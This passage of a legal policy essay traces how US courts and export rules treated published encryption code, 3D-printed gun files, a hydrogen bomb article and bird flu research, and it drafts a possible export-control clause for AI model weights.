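The government also argued that source code was conduct, like burning a flag, and that Snuffle was meant to function, not to communicate. Patel replied that courts ask whether conduct is expressive only when there are no spoken or written words, and Bernstein had written something. She could find no "meaningful difference" between a high-level computer language and German or French. In her view, code could be useful and still be speech, like recipes and do-it-yourself manuals, which are purely practical, or the music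 punched into a player piano roll, which directs a machine. She also cited copyright law, which treats programs as literary works, but warned against taking the comparison too far.

The EFF, a digital-rights group whose lawyers supported Bernstein, said that no American court had previously held that source code was speech under the First Amendment (EFF 1996). But the ruling was preliminary. Patel wrote that she had decided no other substantive issue, and most of Bernstein's claims only had to be non-frivolous to survive at this stage.

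In December 1996 Patel ruled on the merits, holding that the ITAR's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* attributes that holding to inadequate procedural safeguards. But Patel rejected Bernstein's claims that the definition of "export" was too vague and that the licensing system as a whole was too broad.

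*Supplemental Brief for the Appellees* (1996), a filing by government lawyers, reports that on 15 November President Clinton ordered control of most encryption products transferred from the State Department to the Commerce Department. This brought encryption software under the EAR, which generally exempted publicly available software, but Commerce withheld that exemption from encryption software, along with the exemptions for university research and for software already available abroad. Commerce also defined export to include making encryption software available on a website without adequate precautions to keep people outside the country from getting it.

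Bernstein amended his complaint to challenge the new rules, and in August 1997 Patel found them unconstitutional as well. She ordered the Commerce Department to stop enforcing them, but the order was on hold while the government appealed.

### How the Ninth Circuit panel reasoned

On 6 May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote the majority opinion.

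Fletcher first considered whether Bernstein could challenge the licensing rules as a whole without first applying for a licence and being refused. A 1988 Supreme Court case about permits for newspaper boxes allows such a "facial" challenge if the rule gives officials wide discretion over who may speak and is closely connected to expression. She thought the rules easily met the first condition, because officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and the regulations gave no more specific guidance.

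On the second condition, Bernstein had submitted statements from cryptographers and programmers saying that people in the field use source code to explain their methods to each other. A description in English leaves out details on which a cipher's security can depend. Source code gives other researchers those details exactly, and they can compile it to test it. The majority compared this to mathematicians' use of equations and economists' use of graphs, and concluded that source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression. The government had offered no evidence to the contrary. The conclusion therefore rests on evidence about how cryptographers use code, and someone from another field would need to show that their field uses it the same way.

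The government replied that source code differs from a recipe because it can control a computer without informing anyone. One of the majority's two answers was that source code cannot control a computer directly, since a program called a compiler must first translate it into object code. This answer is weak because compiling takes only a few keystrokes, and programs in some languages run without that separate step. Bernstein had earlier argued that code on paper was not functional at all, an argument Patel called "specious" in the same ruling that held source code to be speech.

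Fletcher's better answer was that if even "one drop" of functionality removed constitutional protection, the government could require licenses for spoken commands as soon as computers could obey them. She added that the Supreme Court had not begun its analysis of burning a draft card by asking whether the fire kept the card's owner warm.

The majority also rejected the argument that this was a general law with only incidental effects on speech. A general law such as a building permit requirement rarely gives officials a chance to punish speech, though a city could misuse it against a newspaper that wanted a new printing plant. The encryption rules regularly put scientists' writing before a licensing official. The majority found it irrelevant that the rules covered only exports, because Bernstein's own right to speak was at stake regardless of his audience.

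Having allowed the challenge, the majority asked whether the system had enough safeguards. It used three requirements from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship:

- A restraint may last only for a short, specified time. Commerce had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline, and an internal appeal had only to finish "within a reasonable time".
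- A court must be able to review the decision promptly. The regulations ruled out judicial review.
- The censor must go to court and prove its case. The majority did not decide whether this applied, because the rules had already failed the other two.

The court therefore held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The majority did not hold that every licensing requirement for publishing code would be unconstitutional. A system with clear criteria, firm deadlines and access to a judge would have avoided the defects the opinion relied on.

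### What the panel declined to decide

The court stressed that its holding was narrow. It wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and it expressed no opinion on object code, because Snuffle did not involve any and nobody had presented evidence that cryptographers use it to express ideas. The court also did not decide whether the rules were aimed at the content of speech, which would have subjected them to the strictest form of review.

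The case also did not test the strongest justification for a prior restraint, which is that a publication would directly and immediately endanger the nation. The Supreme Court has suggested that the government may stop such a publication, but the government did not claim that Snuffle, which was four pages of unfinished code, posed that danger.

Had the panel's judgment taken effect, it would nevertheless have reached object code without any finding that object code is speech. Patel's declaration covered encryption devices and technology as well as source code, and the government asked the panel to limit it. The majority assumed that Commerce would still have chosen to control object code, equipment and technology even if it could not license source code. But the regulations used the same terms for everything, and the judges declined to rewrite the regulations line by line, so they left the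 whole declaration in place.

Judge Myron Bright joined the majority but saw merit in the opposing view of what code does. He suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

Judge T.G. Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to communicate, but argued that most people who obtain encryption code want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in any idea it expresses, and that few of them could read it. He therefore considered exporting the code more like supplying a tool than handing out leaflets. He noted that the rules also covered encryption hardware and did not restrict printed articles containing code, which suggested that the government was targeting the code's function. Nelson thought Bernstein might still win, but only by showing that the rules violated his rights when officials applied them to his work.

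The majority and Nelson disagreed partly over whose use of the code should count. The majority considered the researchers who write and read it, while Nelson considered everyone who downloads it. His approach fits a finished program better than it fits Snuffle, which nobody could have used to encrypt a message as it stood. A law that covers both finished programs and code like Snuffle needs a way to distinguish them, and the Commerce rules had none. The government had told the court that it meant to control encryption software "solely on the basis of what it does", regardless of any ideas the software contained.

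### How *Bernstein* ended

The panel's decision never took effect. The government asked for a rehearing en banc, meaning by a larger group of the court's judges, and the court agreed on 30 September 1999. In the order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, Hug (1999) wrote that a majority of the active judges had voted to rehear the case and that the three-judge opinion "is withdrawn".

The larger court never heard the case. In January 2000 the Commerce Department lifted most export controls on publicly available encryption source code, on condition that the publisher notify the government, and the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein's lawyers still objected that he had to notify both the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency when he published code online, but not when he published the same code on paper. *Declaration of Daniel J. Bernstein* (2002) describes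 the effects of the remaining rules when read literally.

At a hearing in October 2002, the government answered that it did not intend to apply the rules so literally. According to *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), the government's lawyer, Tony Coppolino, told Patel that the regulator did not want researchers at conferences "sending us an e-mail every time they change something in an algorithm". He also assured her that commercial book publishers did not need licences.

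Patel then dismissed the suit as unripe, meaning that the dispute was too hypothetical for a court to decide. McCullagh (2003), a reporter for CNET, dated the end of the case to 15 October 2003 and attributed it to the government's assurances. Some accounts wrongly say that the government settled. The dismissal did not decide whether the remaining rules were constitutional, and it would not prevent a new suit if the government threatened to enforce them.

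The Free Speech Center's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* calls Patel's 1997 ruling the leading case on encryption and the First Amendment. It may be the most widely known, but a district court's ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same district. The withdrawn appeal opinion is not precedent in any court, including the Ninth Circuit, so a developer would be making a serious mistake to treat it as settled law. Lawyers can still use its arguments, and a judge who finds them persuasive can adopt them.

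### *Junger v. Daley*

The surviving appeal ruling comes from the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. The case was brought by Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland. He wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show his students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him he needed a licence to export four of them. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but an electronic copy would need a licence if it included controlled software.

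Junger lost in the district court in 1998. Judge James Gwin accepted that code can occasionally be expressive but held that encryption code is "inherently functional". He reasoned that people usually export it to transfer a capability rather than to communicate ideas, so it resembles encryption hardware. Nelson quoted this reasoning at length in his *Bernstein* dissent.

On 4 April 2000, the Sixth Circuit reversed that judgment in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). The panel held unanimously that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas about programming. The court compared code to musical scores, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Fromer's *Harvard Law Review* comment *Constitutional Law* (2001) treated the classification of source code as protected speech as the decision's main point.

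The court still considered function, but at a later stage than Gwin had, when weighing the government's reasons for regulating. The government may have a stronger reason to restrict a program that hides messages from intelligence agencies than an essay about that program. The court pointed to intermediate scrutiny, the level of review Richey had used in *Karn*. Under that standard, the government must show that the harm it fears is real and that its rule would help prevent it. The judges accepted that national security can outweigh the interest in speech, but found that the evidence so far did not show whether it did in this case.

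The Sixth Circuit never carried out that weighing. The encryption rules had changed three months earlier, so it told the district court to examine the new version and decide whether Junger could still bring a facial challenge. It wrote that he had to be able to do so "before any level of judicial scrutiny can be applied". Later courts have sometimes overstated what the decision did. In *United States v. Elcom*, a 2002 case about software that removed copy protection, that court cited *Junger* as having applied intermediate scrutiny to the encryption rules. The Sixth Circuit had discussed that test but had not used it to decide whether the rules were valid.

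*Junger* and the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion both treat source code as expression, but *Bernstein* is much more favorable to publishers. Under its reasoning, a licensing system with unlimited discretion and no judicial review is invalid however dangerous the code may be, unless the government can meet the very demanding test for national emergencies. *Junger*, the only one of the two that is binding anywhere, counts the code's function in the government's favor from the start, though the government must still produce evidence.

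### Source code, object code and the slogan

The slogan "code is speech" is accurate for the source code in these cases. A programmer in Ohio who publishes source code to explain a method can rely on *Junger* for First Amendment protection, even though the code is also functional. But a constitutional challenge can fail when the code is protected. Judge Richey assumed that the First Amendment protected Karn's disk and still ruled against him.

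The slogan is also broader than the evidence before the courts, which was about people who write and read source code. Hardly anyone reads object code, a long series of ones and zeros, to learn an idea. Patel remarked in April 1996 that "even object code" works as a kind of language because it carries the content of the source program in translated form, but in a footnote to the same ruling she left open whether low-level languages, those close to what the machine executes, are speech. The Ninth Circuit panel also left open the question of object code. Another appeals court took it up in 2001, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*.

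There are respectable arguments for and against extending the protection of source code to object code. A translation of protected text usually keeps its protection, and anyone who can freely publish source code can usually give others the means to produce the object code. But the panel protected source code because people use it to communicate, and that reason covers object code only if people also use object code to communicate. It is even harder to apply to model weights, which no human wrote and which have no readable original.

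The courts also never decided whether the government could require a licence under a better-designed system, because the government relaxed its rules before either court could reach a final decision. If Commerce had named the ciphers it considered dangerous, explained why, given itself thirty days to decide and let applicants appeal to a judge, it would have met the main objections in the *Bernstein* opinion. The *Junger* court would have had to weigh the government's evidence against the restriction on speech.

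## Two kinds of published file that US rules still control

Section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exempts published technology and software from American export control, with exceptions in paragraphs (b) and (c). Paragraph (b) keeps some published encryption software under control, and paragraph (c) does the same for certain files that machines use to make guns. The executive branch wrote both exceptions by regulation, without a new act of Congress, and could try to write another for model weights the same way. The encryption exception has narrowed so much since 2000 that most people who publish source code no longer have to do anything to comply. The exception for gun files dates from 2020 and still requires a licence.

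### Encryption after 1996

When President Clinton moved encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department in November 1996, he gave a reason for treating it differently from other software. BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* still repeats that the United States controls encryption programs for their "functional capacity to encrypt information" rather than for any informational value they may have. This was a useful argument against plaintiffs like Bernstein, who said that the rules required a license for speech. It also explains why publication made no difference, since publishing a program doesn't change how well it encrypts.

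An American control could achieve little if foreign companies were free to sell equally strong products, so the United States pressed the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to tighten their own rules. The Wassenaar list had exempted retail software, including encryption software, but in December 1998 the members narrowed the exemption for encryption to mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. Earlier that year the EFF had built a machine that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so finding a 64-bit key takes 256 times as much work, which was within reach of a large intelligence agency.

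The members left the exemption for public-domain software alone, so it still covered strong encryption programs that their authors gave away.

The United States relaxed its own rules thirteen months later. The rule of 14 January 2000, which EPIC's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control* reproduces, adopted the 64-bit allowance and added a separate provision for open source software. An author could now post encryption source code without a licence if users owed no royalty on products they made with it and the author notified the government. The code was still subject to the EAR and was exported under License Exception TSU, which did not cover knowing exports to embargoed countries. Another rule that October revised the treatment of encryption source code again (Federal Register, 2000).

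BIS removed most of the remaining conditions over the next two decades. In January 2011 it removed some published object code from the EAR, and in September 2016 it did the same for public source code if the author had sent the notice. On 29 March 2021 it limited the notice to "non-standard cryptography". Most open-source programs use published standards such as the AES cipher, so most authors no longer have to send it.

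### Posting encryption code today

Under the text of section 742.15 that BIS dated 4 February 2025, a developer who wants to post encryption source code takes these steps:

1. Check whether the program falls under ECCN 5D002, the entry for encryption software. A program that uses cryptography only to verify passwords or signatures generally does not.
2. Post the code where anyone can obtain it and pass it on. Since the 2000 rule BIS has become more generous about money, and code now counts as public even if companies must pay a royalty on products they develop from it.
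3. Decide whether the cryptography is non-standard, which roughly means that no recognised standards body has adopted the method and nobody has otherwise published it.
4. If the cryptography is standard, do nothing more. The code is outside the EAR, as the Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* also advises developers.
5. If it is non-standard, email BIS and the ENC Encryption Request Coordinator, a contact point for the National Security Agency, with the code's web address or a copy.
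6. Send another email if the address changes. A developer who sent a copy instead of an address must send a new one after every change to the encryption functions.

A student with a new cipher like Bernstein's Snuffle would therefore have to send at most an email. BIS's guidance *Encryption items NOT Subject to the EAR* describes the email as a step for public encryption source code in general. This does not match the regulation as amended in 2021, which prevails over the guidance.

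Under paragraph (b), published object code, the compiled form of a program, is exempt from the EAR only if the corresponding source code is also public and meets the conditions above. A developer who keeps the source code of a free phone app secret can instead follow BIS's guidance, which is to classify the app as a mass-market product, send BIS a report, and then rely on the ordinary publication exemption.

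### Is the American rule stricter than Wassenaar's?

The Wassenaar exemption for public-domain software is broader than the US one in two respects. It requires no notice, and it applies to a compiled program whether or not the source code is public. A developer in Berlin could rely on it to post a free program with secret source code, if users may pass the program on, while a developer in Boston would need the mass-market route or some other permission to post the same program.

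The practical difference is now small. In 1999 an American needed a licence to post code that the Wassenaar rules let a European publish freely. Today the stricter US rule usually requires only an email or a report, and most people who publish source code have to send neither.

### Defense Distributed and the State Department

The gun-file dispute began while encryption controls were still loosening. Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by Cody Wilson, designed the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people could make from a computer file with a 3D printer. The pistol has no serial number, so police cannot trace it.

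The company posted its files online in 2012 and 2013. In May 2013 the State Department told it to take them down while officials decided whether they were technical data under the ITAR. The ITAR exemption for public release in any form applies only after official approval, so the department could argue that the company's own posting had not legally made the files public. The company complied, but copies were already on other sites.

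The department took about two years to classify the files. In 2015 the company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued in Texas and asked for an immediate order letting them publish. The district judge refused. On 20 September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the refusal 2–1.

The majority compared the harm that a wrong decision either way would cause, without deciding whether the files were protected speech or whether the company was likely to win. If the court wrongly kept the files offline during the lawsuit, the company would lose some time, but if it wrongly let them go online, foreigners would keep the copies even if the government later won. Judge Edith Jones dissented because she thought the department was imposing a prior restraint on speech.

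This reasoning would help a government in almost any case about a first release, since every digital file is hard to withdraw once published. It would apply to weights at least as well as to gun designs. But it concerns what should happen while a case is pending, so a government could not use it to prove that a permanent ban is lawful.

The government then changed its position in a settlement that became public in July 2018. The State Department agreed to approve the files for unlimited distribution, change its rules, and pay nearly $40,000 of the company's legal costs. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle before the approval could have much effect. Federal judge Robert Lasnik blocked the approval on 31 July, and in November 2019 he held that the department had not adequately explained its reversal.

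### The move to Commerce

Meanwhile, the government was moving most non-military guns from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. BIS's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) explained that these guns gave no "critical military or intelligence advantage" and that many were widely sold in shops. The move alone would have freed the gun files from export control, because posting a file on an open website counts as publication under the EAR. The May 2018 proposal would have allowed this. BIS received nearly 3,000 comments, and its final rule of 23 January 2020 added paragraph (c) to keep the files under control.

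The states sued again the same day, with Washington's attorney general leading those of 21 other states and the District of Columbia. According to the Arms Control Association's *Controversial Firearms Rules Published*, they argued the new limits on posting had loopholes that would make them easy to avoid. On 6 March 2020, three days before the move was due to take effect, a judge in Seattle stopped the State Department from giving up control of the 3D-printing files. According to BIS's *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021), the Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 27 April 2021, and the files passed to Commerce on 26 May. The court ruled that Congress had barred judges from reviewing such changes to the munitions list, so it did not decide whether the new limits were adequate.

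### A file ready for the machine

As the eCFR gave it on 13 August 2026, paragraph (c) keeps a file under control only if all of these things are true:

- The file is software or technology for producing a complete firearm, or its frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism.
- The firearm falls under one of four named entries on the Commerce list.
- Somebody has made the file available by posting it on the internet.
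- The file is in an electronic format and "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment that uses it to make the part.

G-code, one of the formats named in the paragraph, is a list of instructions for a machine, such as where to move the nozzle and how fast. A G-code file for a pistol frame meets the test, but a scanned drawing of the same frame does not, because a person would first have to turn it into a digital model. BIS said in the 2020 rule that people remained free to communicate ideas about such files.

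The test is harder to apply to files that fall between a drawing and a set of machine movements. AMF, the other named format, describes an object's shape, which a program called a slicer must still convert into movements. If AMF counts as ready, then some automatic conversion must be acceptable, but paragraph (c) does not specify how much. Someone could post a design that needs one more manual step and argue that it falls outside the rule. Because the paragraph is limited to certain parts and to internet postings, it also does not cover a file for a firearm magazine or a G-code file on a memory stick that anyone can buy.

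A file that meets the test remains subject to the EAR, and its publisher needs a licence from Commerce before sending it abroad or letting foreigners download it. BIS does not regulate transfers between Americans inside the United States, so a website that admits only Americans in the country can keep distributing the files. Defense Distributed has run roughly this kind of site since 2020.

### New Jersey's law and the 2026 rulings

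Some states went further than the federal government. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing its files to the state's residents. The company took the files off its site and for some months mailed them to customers on memory sticks and cards instead. That November New Jersey made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in the state, by any means, digital instructions that may be used to program a 3D printer to make a gun, a magazine or another component. The law therefore covers files on memory sticks and files for magazines, both of which paragraph (c) leaves out. Josh C notes in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* that a 2022 amendment raised the offence from the third degree to the second.

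The company's challenge reached the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel on 12 February 2026 that the First Amendment covers some computer code, but that courts cannot assume it covers any particular piece. Anyone who invokes it must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Judges should consider the code's technical nature and purpose, how people use it, what it communicates, and who is communicating with whom.

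The panel openly disagreed with *Junger*, in which the Sixth Circuit had compared source code to musical scores. Krause replied that a score has no purely functional use, whereas code can carry out a task without expressing anything. Borrowing an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, she added that if being able to teach something were enough for protection, robbing a bank would be protected because it shows how to rob one.

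Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain which files the law covered, how people used them or what ideas they conveyed. The complaint only listed file types and asserted that every file had technical, artistic and political value. The district court had offered Defense Distributed a chance to add the missing facts, and it declined. The Third Circuit therefore never decided whether gun files are speech. The court also remarked that design files may not fit the usual division between source and object code. Model weights would fit that division even less well.

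In the company's request for Supreme Court review, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Blackman and Flores (2026) report that a federal court in Florida applied the five factors two weeks after the ruling and refused temporary relief to another publisher of gun files. They argue that the Third Circuit considers function too early, when deciding whether code is speech at all, whereas under *Junger* a court considers it later, when weighing the government's reasons.

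The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition, then filed a response on 25 November after the Court requested one on 24 September. The petition was still pending on 2 December. The petition also raises the question of whether the case should have stayed in Texas, so the Court could take the case and decide only that question. New Jersey's law is not an export control, however, and none of these rulings settles whether paragraph (c) is constitutional.

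### Why one needs an email and the other a licence

BIS justifies the two carve-outs in much the same way, citing national security and foreign policy for both. It says that it controls encryption programs for what they do, and that it controls gun files that are ready for a machine while leaving people free to discuss them. This focus on function fits the gun rule, as written, better than the encryption rule, because the readiness test separates a file that makes a gun from a document that describes one. The encryption rule makes nearly the opposite distinction. It is most lenient on source code, which people can read, and stricter on a compiled program whose source is secret, though both can encrypt the same message.

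The different treatment makes more sense given what the government can do with a notice. Officials worried that encryption would stop them from reading foreign messages, and a copy of a new cipher at least lets their cryptographers look for weaknesses. A copy of a gun file would not help police trace a gun made from it. Politics probably mattered too, since the software industry wanted to sell encryption abroad and banks and other businesses needed it, while few large companies had a similar interest in free pistol designs.

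It is hard to find evidence that either carve-out kept files from circulating. PGP spread abroad despite the risk of prosecution, and the government later abandoned most of the control. Defense Distributed took its files down in 2013 and again in 2018 in response to official demands, but Blackman and Flores, the company's own lawyers, write that "millions of downloads" followed its releases. Their figure does not separate downloads abroad, which an export rule could address, from those in the United States.

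The controls may have slowed the spread without stopping it. Some people won't search for a file once it leaves the main site, though nobody has a good count of them. Deterring them could be worthwhile for a gun file, because each printed pistol is a separate danger. Slowing the spread of a powerful model's weights would do less against a foreign intelligence service, which needs only one copy.

### A carve-out clause for weights

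If BIS wanted to treat weights as it treats gun files, it could start by copying paragraph (c):

> (d) The weights of an artificial intelligence model controlled under ECCN [new entry] remain subject to the EAR if they are made available by posting on the internet in an electronic format and are ready to load into a computer to run the model.

The new entry is essential because, without it, most published weights would become EAR99 items, which developers could still send freely to most countries. The entry would have to name weights directly because their legal category is unclear.

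The new entry would also have to specify which models it covers, and the gun rule is a poor template for that. Requiring a file to be ready to use greatly narrows the gun rule, but it would exclude few models, because almost every released weights file is ready to load, from a student's spelling corrector to the most capable model in the world. Replacing "to produce the firearm" with "to run the model" would also remove the reference to a specific danger, because the same model can translate recipes and find flaws in a bank's software. The new entry would therefore need a capability threshold to provide nearly all of its limits. BIS would have to base that threshold on test results or a proxy such as training compute.

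The other borrowed conditions are easy to avoid. A developer could sell the weights on portable drives to anyone who wanted them, instead of posting them on the internet. Or it could publish only the difference between its model and one that is already public. The developers of Vicuna, a chatbot, did something similar in 2023 to comply with Meta's licence. They released a file of differences, which users added to their own copies of Meta's LLaMA weights to get the working model. Such a file does not run on its own, so a developer could argue that it was not ready for loading.

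Copying the gun clause would also produce an absurd result for foreign models. If a Chinese company posted weights above the threshold, an American university that put up a copy for its partners abroad might need a licence to send out a file that anyone could download from China. A better version would cover differences and portable drives, leave copies alone, and give the government a deadline:

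> (d) Weights controlled under ECCN [new entry] remain subject to the EAR when a person makes them available to the public in electronic form, if a user could run the model with them, alone or with other public material, without substantial further training. This paragraph does not apply to:
>
> (1) copies of weights that another person has already made public without violating the EAR;
>
> (2) source code, research papers, or other descriptions of a model or its training; or
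>
> (3) weights that the developer submitted to BIS at least 30 days before release, unless BIS refused permission in writing within that time.

Under this version, an American company that wants to release a model above the threshold submits the weights and waits up to 30 days. The university can share its copy of the Chinese model, and a researcher can publish a paper about either model. Limiting the clause to electronic form weakens it very little, because printing the weights is impractical. Volunteers scanned PGP from a book, but seven billion weights at 5,000 to a page would fill 1.4 million pages.

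The encryption rule, by contrast, has no waiting period between notice and publication. Notice without a waiting period would still be of some use for weights, because officials could test the model and warn the operators of vulnerable systems, but it would come too late to prevent the release. If officials can refuse permission, however, the notice becomes a licence application. The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion suggests that applicants would then need clear criteria, a deadline and prompt access to a judge. BIS could set the criteria and the deadline itself. Congress might have to provide access to a judge, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the usual statute on judicial review.

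The encryption rule's condition that source code be public would not work well for model weights either. It would exempt weights whose developer also published the training code and data. Nobody can reliably work out what a model can do by reading its training data, whereas a program's source code shows how it encrypts. Publishing the code and data would also make a dangerous model easier to reproduce.

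Modified models would still be a problem under the better version. Suppose an American fine-tunes the published Chinese model for an afternoon to improve its legal English. The new weights are no longer a copy, so if the model is above the threshold, the American must submit them to BIS, even though the change added nothing dangerous. BIS could exempt modifications that used little computing power. But small modifications aren't always harmless, because a short round of fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards.

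Leaks are harder to deal with. If a thief posts an American company's weights, the release violates the EAR and exception (1) does not apply. An American researcher who later sends the file to a colleague in Canada could need a licence, even though the colleague could easily find it online. Extending the exception to leaked files would remove this inconsistency, but it would also reward anyone who arranged a leak.

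The clause's largest gap is that, like the gun rule, it would still let a developer give the weights to any American in the United States who passed a check. Defense Distributed's site shows that a small company can run such checks. A recipient could then post the file abroad, much as somebody leaked the first LLaMA weights. That would break the law, but the government could not get the file back.

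## Attempts to stop a first publication: the hydrogen bomb article and the bird flu papers

An exemption for public information clearly protects someone who passes on a file that anyone can already get. It is less clear whether it protects the person who first publishes the file, because the information was not yet public when that person acted. The legal status of open weights depends largely on this question. If the exemption covers only later copies, anyone may share a model once it is released, but a government can still stop the developer from releasing it.

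Two governments have tried to stop a first publication of this kind. In 1979 the United States went to court over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, and in 2012 the Netherlands told a virologist that he needed an export licence to publish a paper on bird flu. Both authors argued that the information was already public, but a trial court disagreed in each case. No higher court confirmed either ruling.

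### The hydrogen bomb article

On 27 February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article and asked it to check the technical details. In the article, the freelance writer Howard Morland explained how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had worked out from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants, without access to classified documents. Within days the department replied that much of the article was "restricted data", a legal category of nuclear information, and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

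Judge Robert Warren set out the arguments in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979). The magazine said that any diligent reader could already find the information, and that other countries had it or could get it. The government accepted that some of it was public, but argued that nobody had published the core of the article, and that public facts could become dangerous when someone selected and combined them. The physicist Hans Bethe said in a sworn statement for the government that the public literature did not reveal the design.

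Warren sided with the government. He thought the article could give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". As an example, he described how French physicists in the late 1930s left an elementary step out of their equation for a chain reaction, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He did not consider the article a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he pointed out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb, some 26 years after the first American one, although the magazine claimed the information was easy to find. This last point is weak, since most countries had neither the means nor the wish to build one.

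Warren then compared the consequences of ruling wrongly either way. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but the error could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing it could result in nuclear war. The Fifth Circuit reasoned similarly about gun files in 2016. The problem is that this reasoning lets a large enough harm justify stopping publication even if it is very unlikely, and Warren was inconsistent about how likely it was. He wrote in his opinion that the article "could possibly" help a country develop a hydrogen bomb faster, but in his formal findings that it "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage".

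Before ruling, Warren offered to appoint a panel of scientists and journalists to mediate the dispute over the deletions. The mediation did not take place, and he issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a full trial. The injunction covered only the restricted data, so the magazine could have printed the rest of the article.

### Information that is secret from its creation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines restricted data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the law restricts it from the moment someone works it out, even if no official has ever seen it. It stays restricted until the government declassifies it or removes it from the category. Ordinary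 American classification, by contrast, starts when an official decides that particular government information is sensitive, and it mainly binds people who have agreed to protect that information.

The definition of restricted data has no exemption for published material. A physicist who worked out a new weapon design on her own would hold restricted data. She would break the law if she communicated it with reason to believe it would be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. Warren held that communicating includes printing in a magazine.

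He called the statute the most vital difference between this case and the Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court refused in 1971 to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. But he also concluded that, because of the harm he expected, he could have granted the injunction without any statute.

Warren found that Morland's article contained concepts that were not public, so he did not have to decide whether an article made up entirely of public facts could be restricted data. But he remarked that choosing and combining the relevant facts itself takes expertise, which suggests he had some sympathy for the government's argument.

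### How the case ended

The magazine appealed. On 16 September 1979, before the appeals court ruled, a small newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a Californian programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The letter described much of the same design, and the government dropped its case the next day. The appeals court's entry for *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, 1979) records only that it dismissed the case on 1 October. *The Progressive* ran the article in November.

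The injunction failed because it bound only one magazine, and other people could work out the same design. The lawsuit probably made this more likely by publicizing the fact that an amateur could do it. The Act applied to Hansen's letter as much as to Morland's article, but nobody prosecuted Hansen, and a prosecution would not have made the design secret again.

Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion continues to provide precedent for classification decisions. Other judges may find it persuasive, but it is a preliminary ruling by a single district judge, and no higher court reviewed it. The Act is still in force.

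It is hard to judge from the nuclear record whether this kind of secrecy works. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, and note that there are no widely publicised reports of a non-state group with a nuclear weapon. That is weak evidence for secrecy, because bomb material is scarce and expensive to make. Their better example is from 1940, when physicists in the United States, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. The physicists in 1940 had agreed to keep their result secret, whereas in 1979 the author wanted to publish, and enough was already public for a hobbyist to manage without his article.

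### A licence for a scientific paper

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. The team had engineered some mutations, then passed the virus from ferret to ferret until others appeared. As few as five mutations could be enough for airborne spread, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. Fouchier submitted his results to the American journal *Science*, and a team led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka submitted a similar paper to *Nature*.

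The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an American panel, recommended in December 2011 that the journals leave out details of the methods. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that the board had no legal authority over publication, so this was only a request. In March 2012 the board read revised versions and changed its mind, although a third of its members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May.

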